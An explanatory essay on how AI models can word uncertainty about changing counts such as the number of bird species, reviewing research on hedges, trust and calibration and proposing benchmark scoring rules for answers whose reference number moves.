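There is also a case for giving exact figures more often. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2023) discusses people who round a forecast of 12% to 10% to avoid seeming too sure of it. He points out that listeners can't always tell whether a round number is an approximation. Someone who hears "11,000 species" can't tell whether the speaker rounded to the nearest hundred or thousand, or whether the list contains exactly 11,000. His title suggests giving the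 precise estimate and explaining separately how firm it is.

Giving the exact number works well for a checklist total that the model has just looked up, because every digit is correct for a particular version and the model can add that the total changes every year. It works less well for a total that comes only from the model's training data. The last three digits of 11,017 are of little use to someone who wants the current number, and they may lead people to think the figure is current.

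## Wording the uncertainty and the context

A good short answer starts with the number, rounded as far as the evidence requires, and then adds only context that would affect how the user uses that number. For the bird question, that could be the date of the figure, the list it comes from or the reason the total changes.

A language model should give the date if the number comes from its memory, or if the user will keep the number for years. It should name the list if the user wants every digit, since AviList and eBird gave different totals for 2025. It should explain why the number changed if the user might draw a conclusion from the change. For example, someone writing an essay on conservation might take a rising total as good news, and needs to know that nearly all of the rise came from committees reclassifying birds. For someone who only wonders whether there are hundreds or thousands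 of kinds of bird, "about 11,000" is a complete answer.

### Three things a hedge can mean

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "about" or "probably". Many hedges don't make clear what is uncertain. "The exact number of bird species is uncertain" could mean that the model is unsure what number the sources give, that the sources give different numbers, or that the people who maintain the number will revise it. These cases need different wording, and the user can respond to each differently.

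| What is uncertain | Clearer wording | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unsure what the sources say | "I remember about 11,000, but I haven't checked a current list." | Look it up, or ask the model to |
| The sources disagree | "For 2025, AviList has 11,131 species and eBird has 11,167." | Choose a list |
| The maintainers will revise the number | "eBird publishes a new total each year, usually in October." | Note the date and check again later |

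A model may recall a number unreliably, the number may change, and sources may give different numbers. Any of these can be true without the others. A model that has just opened eBird's 2025 notice can report the total correctly, but the next update will still change it. A model may recall eBird's 2022 total unreliably, although that figure is settled. AviList's and eBird's totals for 2025 would still differ even if neither ever published another version.

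A hedge that gives the wrong reason for the uncertainty can mislead the user. If a model writes "I'm not sure" when the lists differ, the user may search for confirmation, find one of the two totals and accept it as the answer. If it writes "experts disagree" when its recall of the number is poor, the user may think that no better answer exists, when a search would find one in seconds. If it writes "the number keeps changing" to explain the gap between the lists, the user may assume that eBird's higher total is the newer version of AviList's.

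### How readers respond to ranges and caveats

Writers often leave out uncertainty because they worry that readers will trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether readers do, first in four online experiments with 4,249 participants in total, then in a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

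In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom, the number of tigers left in India or the rise in global temperature since 1880. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the estimate with a verbal caveat that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Higher ratings in the table mean more uncertainty or more trust.

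| Average rating | Estimate only | Estimate and range | Estimate and verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Both additions made the number seem more uncertain, but only the verbal caveat significantly reduced trust. The team measured the size of each effect with Cohen's *d*:

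*d* = difference between two group averages / standard deviation of the ratings

The verbal caveat reduced trust in the number by 0.75. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The results were similar for all three topics, including tigers, the topic closest to a count of bird species.

When the team combined all four experiments, verbal caveats reduced trust in the number by 0.55 and ranges by 0.15. Verbal caveats also reduced trust in the source by 0.21, while ranges barely affected it. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range is precise enough to avoid the bad impression that vague statements make. A model could therefore write that AviList and eBird differed by 36 species in 2025, rather than that "sources vary".

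People should sometimes put less trust in a number, such as the last digits of a three-year-old count of bird species. But "it could be higher or lower" gives no idea of how much, so it may also lead people to doubt that there are about 11,000 species, which is hardly in question.

Giving the size of the uncertainty may not be enough either. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range had no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed, perhaps because people couldn't judge whether the range was wide. A comparison might help. Many people won't know whether 36 species is a lot, but they can understand that the two lists differ by about 0.3%.

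The third experiment compared eight versions of a news report that UK unemployment had fallen by 116,000. People who read "an estimated 116,000" found the number no more uncertain than people who read "116,000". Adding a range after the figure made it seem more uncertain but did not significantly reduce trust in it. Giving a range with no central figure reduced trust by about 0.35. These results give some support for stating the number first and the range second.

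The fourth experiment used a more divisive subject, immigration. The wording "around 101,000" had no more effect than "estimated" had. People's attitudes to immigration influenced how much they trusted the figure but not how they responded to the wording.

The "about" in "about 11,000" may therefore not warn anyone that the figure could be out of date. The phrase may work better than "around 101,000", because people tend to take rounder numbers as approximate, but the experiments did not test this. "About" still makes the answer accurate, but if the age of the figure matters, the model should give the date.

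The effects were weaker outside the online experiments. On the BBC website, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (*d* = 0.19) but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), a larger study with 10,519 participants, found that ranges around COVID-19 statistics may slightly reduce trust in the number but do not affect trust in its source.

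Individual reactions vary around these averages. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

Van der Bles and colleagues studied uncertainty about how large something is now. They did not test telling readers that two sources disagreed or that a committee would revise the number next year, so their results are only indirect evidence about those statements. They also used news stories and summaries of official reports, and people may respond differently to a chatbot.

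### How users respond to a chatbot's hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues tested hedges in the answers of a fictional AI search engine (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024). They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any other source. The AI answered only four of the eight correctly.

One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's answers without hedges. The other two groups saw hedges on half of the answers, written either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

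| Result | No AI | AI without hedges | General hedges | First-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Final answer was correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and increased their accuracy, compared with answers without hedges. General hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. Most of the gain in accuracy came from questions the AI got wrong, although people without AI still did best on those.

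The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. But this group was also less willing to use the system in future, rating their willingness 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 among people who saw no hedges. The AI in this study was wrong half the time, so extra caution was bound to help. It would help much less with an answer like "about 11,000", which is very likely to be right.

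Kim and colleagues also asked people why they thought the system had expressed uncertainty. In the first-person group, 20.7% blamed the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw general hedges. People in the general group more often blamed conflicting or unreliable information, or the difficulty of the question (51.5% against 41.3%). This suggests that "I'm not sure" is better suited to a model's own doubt and "it's not clear" to disagreement between sources. However, many people in the first-person group also blamed the information or the question, so a model should state the reason for its uncertainty outright instead of relying on a pronoun to convey it.

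Small differences in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when it began with a particular phrase.

| Opening phrase | Share of people who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

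All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements for each phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. The gap between "I'm not sure, maybe" and the rest is far too large to be chance. If a model began an answer about birds with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", most people would probably disregard a number that is accurate to within a few per cent.

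People find it hard to tell when a model is likely to be right unless its wording conveys how uncertain it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and the researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities.

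The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The participants scored only 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their ordinary explanations did not convey.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the stated confidence and the length of the response. The shortest responses contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", with a median of nine words. The long explanations had medians of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People were more confident in long explanations than in short ones, with a Bayes factor of 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it did not. But long explanations did not help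 people tell right answers from wrong ones, since the AUROC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest responses.

A long list of caveats might therefore offset some of the doubt it is meant to raise, because its length could make the answer more convincing. The study did not test lists of caveats, but some of its long explanations included reasons for doubt.

The team also estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings of answers where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low. Participants' estimates were then closer to the models' actual accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But when participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they were no more accurate than before. The models are old, but how people read a phrase like "I am not sure"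 has probably changed less than the models have.

### Whether hedges match a model's uncertainty

Matching the wording to the model's confidence requires a model that hedges when it is unsure and not otherwise. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, developed an early test of this. For an answer that makes one claim, their score is:

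faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim based only on its wording. The researchers measured confidence by having the model answer the question 20 more times and calculating the share of those answers that did not contradict the original.

Suppose a model answers "There are 11,017 bird species" and, when asked 20 more times, gives a different number eight times, so its confidence is 0.6. The flat statement has a decisiveness of about 1, so its faithfulness is 0.6. If the model had written "probably 11,017" and readers took that to mean a 70% chance, its faithfulness would be 0.9.

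The team averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. On this measure, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini scored 0.52 to 0.57 and used no hedges. When the prompt asked them to express uncertainty, the best score was 0.70, but the hedges were only weakly related to confidence. The models sometimes hedged answers they gave consistently and did not hedge answers they gave inconsistently.

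More recent models still have trouble with this. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They allowed for a model that uses hedges differently from people but consistently. For example, if a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, a developer could learn what its "perhaps" meant.

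For each hedge, the researchers calculated the model's average confidence in sentences that used it, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset but 0.26 on questions from other datasets. An error of 0.26 means that if "probably" went with 70% confidence on one dataset, it might go with 44% or 96% on another.

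Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its different hedges also marked similar levels of confidence. Most models seemed to rank their hedges fairly consistently across datasets, largely because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a category. Without that category, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether such a model hedges at all may therefore be more informative than which hedge it chooses.

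*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models' stated confidence is also too high on average, so giving a percentage is not an easy fix.

A model could hedge perfectly by these standards and still mislead people about a count that changes. The score compares the model's wording only with its own consistency, so a model that gave the same outdated total every time would get a perfect score for stating it without hedging.

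Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) accept this limitation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They call errors a model makes with real confidence "honest mistakes", and argue that only more knowledge can prevent them. They exclude ambiguous and disputed questions, so their proposal covers a model's own uncertainty but not disagreement between sources.

A model can guard against honest mistakes about changing counts even before it has the new number. It can recognise that bird totals change and date its figure, even when its answers are consistent. It should therefore decide whether to mention revisions based on the kind of question, and whether to say "I'm not sure" based on its confidence. "eBird's 2023 list" also has an advantage over "probably" because it means the same thing in every answer and anyone can check it.

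### Four answers, rewritten

All the answers quoted below are constructed examples.

The answer "There are 11,017 species of birds" is falsely precise if the user wants today's number. The figure is eBird's total from 2023, but the sentence leaves out both the date and the list. A model answering from memory could write "About 11,000 species." If the user seems to want more detail, it could write "About 11,000. eBird's 2023 list had 11,017, and the total has probably risen since then."

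The caveat in "There are 11,167 species of birds, but this changes" is true, but it doesn't include a date or the size of the changes, so the user can't tell whether next year's total is likely to be 11,200 or 15,000. It resembles the verbal caveat that reduced trust most in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues. A better answer is "There are about 11,000 species of birds. eBird listed 11,167 in 2025, and recent updates have each added roughly 20 to 130."

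The next example consists mostly of caveats:

> Many sources suggest around 11,000 species, but authorities use different criteria, and some researchers believe the true number may be much higher. Taxonomy keeps changing and my information may be out of date, so I suggest checking an expert source.

Every sentence is defensible, but the number doesn't appear until the fifty-first of 52 words. The paragraph mentions future revisions, disagreement between sources and the model's uncertainty without showing how much any of them matters. It also tells the user to consult an expert source, which a model with a search tool could do itself. A better version is "About 11,000. AviList and eBird differed by only 36 species in 2025, though some researchers use a definition of species that gives a much higher number." Most people need only the "About 11,000", and the last clause is worth including only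 if the user is interested in what counts as a species.

The answer "There are about 11,000 species of birds, and the number keeps growing as new species are discovered" is short and correctly rounded, but it gives the wrong reason for the change. Newly described or newly recognised birds made up only about one in forty of eBird's recent additions. The user might conclude that explorers find a hundred new birds a year, or that the total can never fall. A better answer is "About 11,000. The number changes mainly because scientists reclassify birds they already know about."

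The same reason would be correct for the number of known moons of Saturn. A model trained on this explanation for many other counts could easily apply it to birds too. If a model lacks reliable information about why a number changes, it should leave the reason out, because a wrong reason misinforms the user and may make the answer more convincing.

### The same question from three users

The best wording also depends on who is asking. These answers are invented examples too, and the last one assumes the model has checked AviList.

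| User | Answer |
|---|---|
| A child doing homework | "There are about 11,000 kinds of birds." |
| Someone entering one number in a quiz | "11,000" |
| A scientist who needs a citation | "AviList version 2025 recognises 11,131 species. A 2026 version is also available, so check which one you need." |

The child needs a number to write down and does not need the names of checklists. If the homework is about why scientists change their minds, the model could add, "Sometimes scientists decide that one kind of bird is really two, so they change the number."

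The quiz leaves no room for a caveat, so the model should give one number without objecting to the format. If the quiz requires an exact total, the right answer is the one its author wrote down, which depends on the list and date the author used. For a quiz from the summer of 2023 based on eBird's list, that would probably be 10,906, not 11,017. The model should give the total that best fits the quiz's date. If it can write outside the answer box, it should name the list there.

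The scientist needs the exact total with its list and version. If the model can't open the list, it should not present a remembered total as ready to cite. It could write, "I remember 11,131 for AviList version 2025, but check the list before you cite it." A first-person hedge works well here because the doubt is about the model's memory and the user can settle it by checking.

### Do caveats waste people's time?

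One could object that this much detail is excessive for a trivial question. Most people who ask how many bird species there are will do nothing important with the answer, and they didn't ask about taxonomy. At four words a second, the 52-word answer above takes 13 seconds to read, so a million readers would spend about 3,600 hours on it, mostly to learn that there are about 11,000 species.

Yona and colleagues also point out that if a model hedges every answer equally, users can't tell which answers are doubtful. If a chatbot attaches the same warning to a bird count and to a drug dose, people may learn to skip the warning in both. In Kim and colleagues' study, people who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again.

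But leaving out all context has drawbacks too. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles warns that people may feel misled when very uncertain estimates are presented as absolute. Someone who learns from a chatbot that there are exactly 11,017 bird species, and then reads 11,167 on eBird's website, may doubt the chatbot's other answers.

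A short clause mostly avoids both problems. A user who reads "About 11,000, depending on the list" learns that more than one total exists and won't be surprised by a different figure on a website. If the age of the number matters more, the clause can be "as of 2023". If the user is likely to wonder why the number changes, it can be "and it changes as scientists reclassify birds".

Even a clause of context is unnecessary if it wouldn't affect what the user does. A child who writes "about 11,000" in a homework book doesn't need to know which update the number came from. If the child asks why the number isn't exact, the model can explain then.

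## Scoring answers when the reference number moves

A developer who wants a model to say "about 11,000" from memory and "11,167" after a lookup needs a test that shows whether it does. Most tests of factual knowledge can't show this, because their makers either leave out questions whose answers change or keep using a recorded answer after it is out of date.

### Tests that avoid changing answers

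SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions from OpenAI, takes the first approach. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) required every question to have a single answer that would not change over time. Question writers could meet this requirement by naming a particular season of a television series, for instance, but not by just adding "as of 2023", which the team thought contrived. A second person independently answered each question and judged whether the answer would stay the same.

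"How many bird species are there?" would fail these checks. "How many species did eBird's 2023 list contain?" might pass, but it only tests whether a model remembers the figure 11,017. The rules suit SimpleQA's purpose of measuring recall with questions that are easy to mark and stay usable for years. They also allow a model to get a perfect score without recognising that a number changes.

Newer tests have kept the same policy. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which describes a group of tests from Google, limits its memory test to facts that are static or tied to a date in the question. For its search test, three raters had to agree that an answer was unlikely to change in the next five years, although changing answers are one of the main reasons to search. The paper acknowledges that the tests do not cover fast-changing information.

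Even a strict filter can let a changing number through. One published example from the memory test is "cristian mijares record", with the answer 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. That answer stays correct only if the boxer never has another professional fight.

### Answer keys that go out of date

Older tests were built less carefully, and the EverGreenQA team found outdated answers in them. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how such answers affect models' scores. They picked out the time-sensitive questions in five tests, searched the web for the current answers in July 2025 and compared these with the answer keys. They then counted how often a model was marked wrong for giving the current answer. Both columns below are shares of the time-sensitive questions.

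| Test | Year | Outdated reference answers | Current answers from GPT-4o mini marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 22% |

The problem is real, but these figures are probably too high. BoolQ's questions are yes-or-no, and 64% of the answers are unlikely to have flipped in six years. The Natural Questions row is also suspicious. A key can wrongly reject a current answer only if the key is outdated, so for that row to be right, GPT-4o mini would have had to give the current answer to almost every question with an outdated key, a year after the model's release. Probably the automatic comparison of answers was too loose or the searches returned wrong answers. In the team's check, about 10% of the retrieved answers did not match the evidence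 behind them.

An outdated answer key biases scores towards models with outdated knowledge, a fault that developers want to remove. If the key still gives 10,906 bird species, a model that has learned nothing since 2022 is marked correct, while one that looks up the newer figure of 11,167 is marked wrong.

### How existing tests mark approximate numbers

SimpleQA grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its grader, a language model with written instructions, marks a number correct only if it is right to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference is "120k", for example, "115k" is correct and "113k" is incorrect, while "around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference.

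Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions and replaced this rule with an acceptable range for each numerical answer. They generally require an exact match for counts up to 50, allow about 1% either way for counts from 51 to 10,000, and allow about 5% for larger counts. They also removed questions whose sources disagreed by more than 5%.

A margin of 5% around 11,167 runs from 10,609 to 11,725. That range includes every eBird total since 2021 and BirdLife's 11,524, so a grader using it could not detect a stale bird count. If the world had 9,900 bird species, the margin would be 1%, or 99 species, and two years of growth at eBird's recent average of 86 species a year would exceed it. A two-year-old total would therefore pass or fail depending on which side of 10,000 it fell. Haas and colleagues allowed 5% even for a question that asked for the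 "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle, which weakens the argument that a checklist total needs an exact match whatever its size.

A third test has a separate mark for answers that are right but too coarse. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and business. If the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct. The main score is:

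index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Here *c*, *i* and *p* are the numbers of correct, incorrect and partially correct answers, and *a* is the number of questions the model declined to answer. Partially correct answers appear only in the denominator, so they score the same as "I don't know".

The next table applies the three sets of rules to a bird question with a reference answer of 11,167.

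| Answer | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| "11,017" | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |
| "About 11,000" | Not attempted | Probably correct | Partially correct, worth nothing |
| "I don't know" | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted |

"About 11,000" is the best of the three answers for a model without search, but none of the tests gives it more credit than both of the others. Adding a date would not help either, because the SimpleQA Verified grader marks only the part of a response that directly answers the question. "11,017 on eBird's 2023 list" therefore gets the same grade as "11,017".

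### How current models score

Models have improved quickly on these tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score when SimpleQA Verified came out. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5% accuracy for that model and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Haas and colleagues found that models with search tools answered nearly every question correctly, which makes sense for questions with one settled answer.

Only three models scored above zero on AA-Omniscience in 2025, and the best score was 4.8. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is larger than the difference in scores.

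Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, measured as the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not fully correct. Argon is not among the top three on the index, so it can have answered at most about half of the questions correctly, and it must have declined or partially answered nearly all the rest. Declining at the right time is useful, but it is a different skill from giving a rounded number with a date.

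The instructions in the prompt also affect the results. Jackson and colleagues tell models that it is better to decline than to be wrong. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Epoch AI has instead told models since August 2026 that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Among the models that Epoch retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. Measuring how a model expresses uncertainty therefore requires more than one prompt.

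### The interval score

Unlike coverage, the interval score penalises width as well as misses. It comes from Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*:

*S* = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × *d*

The lower and upper ends of the range are *l* and *u*, so the first term is the width. As in conformal prediction, α is the acceptable share of misses, so it is 0.1 for a 90% range. The last symbol, *d*, is the distance by which the range misses the reference number *y*. It equals *l* − *y* if the reference is below the range, *y* − *u* if it is above, and zero if it is inside. A lower score is better. (Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front of the formula, so in their version a higher score is better.)

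For a 90% range, 2/α is 20, so each species of distance outside the range adds as many penalty points as 20 species of width. Raising the upper limit by one species always adds one penalty point, but it removes 20 if the true total is above the limit. The change therefore improves the expected score only if the model assigns more than a 5% probability to a total above the limit. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so the model gets its best expected score by leaving a 5% chance on each side, as a 90% range should.

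Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), in the 1970s researchers developed such rules into a systematic way of judging forecasts, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology.

Here are the scores for several answers about birds, treating a single number as a range with no width.

| Answer | Score against eBird's 11,167 | Score against AviList's 11,131 |
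|---|---|---|
| 11,017 | 3,000 | 2,280 |
| 11,167 | 0 | 720 |
| 11,010 to 11,025 | 2,855 | 2,135 |
| 11,000 to 11,300 | 300 | 300 |
| 9,000 to 18,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

The old total of 11,017 misses eBird's 2025 total by 150 species, which at 20 points per species is a penalty of 3,000. The range from 11,000 to 11,300 contains both lists' totals, so its score is just its width. It would also contain eBird's next total after any gain of up to 133 species, more than the list gained in any of its last four updates. The exact answer 11,167 matches eBird's total but loses 720 points on the other list. The widest range contains both totals but scores worst because it gives the user so little information.

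Gneiting and Raftery also show why coverage and average width together are not enough to judge a method. They simulated 100,000 forecasts with each of three methods, and all three had about 95% coverage. The method with the narrowest ranges on average got a worse interval score than the standard method, because its ranges shrank to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest. A model that gives sensible ranges for populations but a single, outdated figure for birds would have a similar fault.

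The raw score is in the question's units, so a small percentage error in the world's population would outweigh every error about birds in an average. Replacing *l*, *u* and *y* with their logarithms fixes this for any count above zero, and the rule stays proper. With natural logarithms, 11,017 scores 0.27 against the eBird total, 11,000 to 11,300 scores 0.03, and 9,000 to 18,000 scores 0.69.

### Scoring a bare figure and "about 11,000"

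A model that answers "11,017" hasn't claimed to be 90% sure of it, so treating the answer as a 90% range with no width may seem unfair. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a gentler alternative, the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole probability distribution with the reference number. For a single figure, the score equals the absolute error, so 11,017 scores 150. If every value in a range is equally likely, 11,000 to 11,300 scores about 26 and 9,000 to 18,000 scores about 1,355. The three answers rank in the same order as before, so their ranking doesn't depend on the factor of 20.

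If an answer gives a date and a source for its figure, the marker should check the figure against that source for that date. "eBird's 2023 list had 11,017 species" is true, so its error is zero. If the user asked for the current number, the marker can record separately that the answer is accurate but old. Scoring the answer against the current number would penalise a model for being open about the age of its figure.

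"About 11,000" has no definite limits, so its score depends on how the marker reads it.

| Reading of "about 11,000" | Score against eBird | Score against AviList |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 11,000 | 3,340 | 2,620 |
| To the nearest hundred (10,950 to 11,050) | 2,440 | 1,720 |
| To the nearest thousand (10,500 to 11,500) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

On the first reading, the rounded answer scores worse than the stale 11,017, which would encourage developers to prefer false precision. Reading the rounded answer to the nearest thousand is fairer, because three zeros after "about" normally suggest that much rounding. But "about 10,000" could still mean 9,500 to 10,500, which scores 14,340 against the eBird total, or 5,000 to 15,000, which scores 10,000. The test's makers should choose a reading before they see any answers, ideally after asking some ordinary readers what range they would understand.

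Even on the most favorable reading, "about 11,000" gets a worse interval score than "11,000 to 11,300". The rounded number is the better answer for a child's homework, but no value of α makes the score reflect that. The interval score is therefore most useful for prompts that ask for a range. For ordinary questions, a marker should check whether the rounded number is accurate and then judge the rest of the answer separately.

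### A test for changing counts

No published test seems to combine everything needed to score answers about changing counts, but most of the parts exist. The test proposed here starts with dated reference numbers from at least two maintained sources, where that many exist. For birds, these would include eBird's and AviList's totals for each year, with the version and release date.

Keeping the old totals lets the marker diagnose an error. If a model answers 11,017, the marker can see from the file that this was eBird's 2023 total. An answer of 11,412 matches nothing in the file, so the model may have invented it or found an unreliable page. A developer would fix these faults differently.

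If an answer names its source, the marker should use that source's number. If it gives an exact number without naming a source, the marker can use whichever accepted total gives the worst score, since the user might have had any of the lists in mind. An unsourced "11,167" would then score 720, and "11,167 on eBird's 2025 list" would score zero.

The questions should cover all four reasons why numbers change, along with stable questions as controls.

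| Type of question | Example | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| The thing itself changes | What is the population of Canada? | Dated estimates from the national statistics office and the United Nations |
| The record grows | How many known moons does Saturn have? | A dated catalogue |
| People reclassify things | How many bird species are there? | Dated totals from eBird and AviList |
| The total is an inference | How many species live on Earth? | Several published estimates, with their methods |
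| Stable, on a changing subject | How many species does AviList v2025 list? | 11,131 |
| Stable | What is the boiling point of water at sea level? | 100 °C |

The marker can't calculate an interval score for the number of species on Earth, because nobody knows the right answer. For questions like this, the marker should check whether the model gives a number that a published study supports and calls it an estimate.

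Each question needs several wordings, such as "How many kinds of bird exist?" and "What is the world total of bird species?" A model that answers "about 11,000" to one and "11,017" to the other has probably learned to respond to particular wording. But the wordings must mean the same thing. A question about birds "known to science" may include extinct species, so its correct number could be different.

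Each question should also appear with a neutral prompt and with one that presses for an exact figure, such as "Give one number with no explanation." The model should comply with the second prompt, and the marker should not deduct points for a missing caveat. The marker should check whether the number is a real total from a maintained list or one the model made up.

Testers should run the test both with and without search. Every model in Google's search test used the same search engine, which makes the comparison fair. Search results change from day to day, so the tester should save the pages each model saw. In the run without search, the marker can compare an answer with both the current total and the last total published before the model's training cutoff. A model that gives the last total before its cutoff has recalled the number correctly, but should still have rounded it or given its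 date.

### Measuring needless hedging

A model could do well on the changing questions by adding "about" and a warning to everything. The stable controls catch this:

needless hedging rate = correct answers with a hedge / all correct answers to stable questions

Control questions have answers that don't change. If a model answers 100 of them correctly but adds a needless hedge to 12, such as "about 100 °C, though this may have changed", its rate of needless hedging is 12%. "100 °C at sea level" would not count as a needless hedge, because the condition is part of the answer.

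The hedging rate on controls is most useful when compared with the rate on changing questions. Suppose one model hedges 90% of its answers about changing numbers and 85% of its answers to controls, while another hedges 70% and 5%. The first model hedges more often where it should, but users can learn almost nothing from its hedges about which numbers change.

Some hedges on controls reflect real uncertainty, because a model may not be sure of an obscure but settled fact. The tester can reduce this problem by using controls that the model answers correctly in ten out of ten attempts. The tester can also put the answer in the prompt, which leaves no reason for doubt. The AviList control is especially useful in this form. A model given the AviList v2025 page should answer 11,131 without adding that bird totals change.

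*The FACTS Leaderboard* reports a "hedging rate", which is the share of questions that a model did not attempt. This rate does not measure how often a model added "about" or "this may have changed" to an answer it did give. GPT-5 mini's hedging rate was 67.6% in the memory test and 22.5% in the search test, while Gemini 3 Pro's was 1.4% and 4.4%.

### A rubric for the rest of the answer

A numerical score can't tell whether the context in an answer is useful or true. Three yes-or-no checks cover most of what it misses.

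| Check | When to apply it | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | An exact number from memory, or one the user will keep | "eBird's 2023 list had 11,017." | "There are currently 11,017." |
| Source | An exact number that differs between sources | "AviList v2025 has 11,131." | "Experts recognise 11,131." |
| Reason | The answer explains why the number changes | "Scientists reclassify known birds." | "Explorers keep finding new birds." |

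The second column matters as much as the others, because a marker who expected all three in every answer would encourage long answers in which the number is hard to find. An answer that gives no reason should also score higher than one that gives a wrong reason.

People should mark at least some of the answers. Wei and colleagues disagreed with only two of the 300 decisions they checked from SimpleQA's automatic grader, but SimpleQA's answers are short and don't change. When Haas and colleagues had that grader mark the same responses ten times each, the answers it marked inconsistently included soft refusals and approximate numbers, such as "180 stars per hour" where the reference was 200. Answers about changing counts will contain far more of both, so two people should independently mark a sample before anyone relies on a model to mark the rest.

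### How many questions a test needs

Coverage from a small test can be badly off by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

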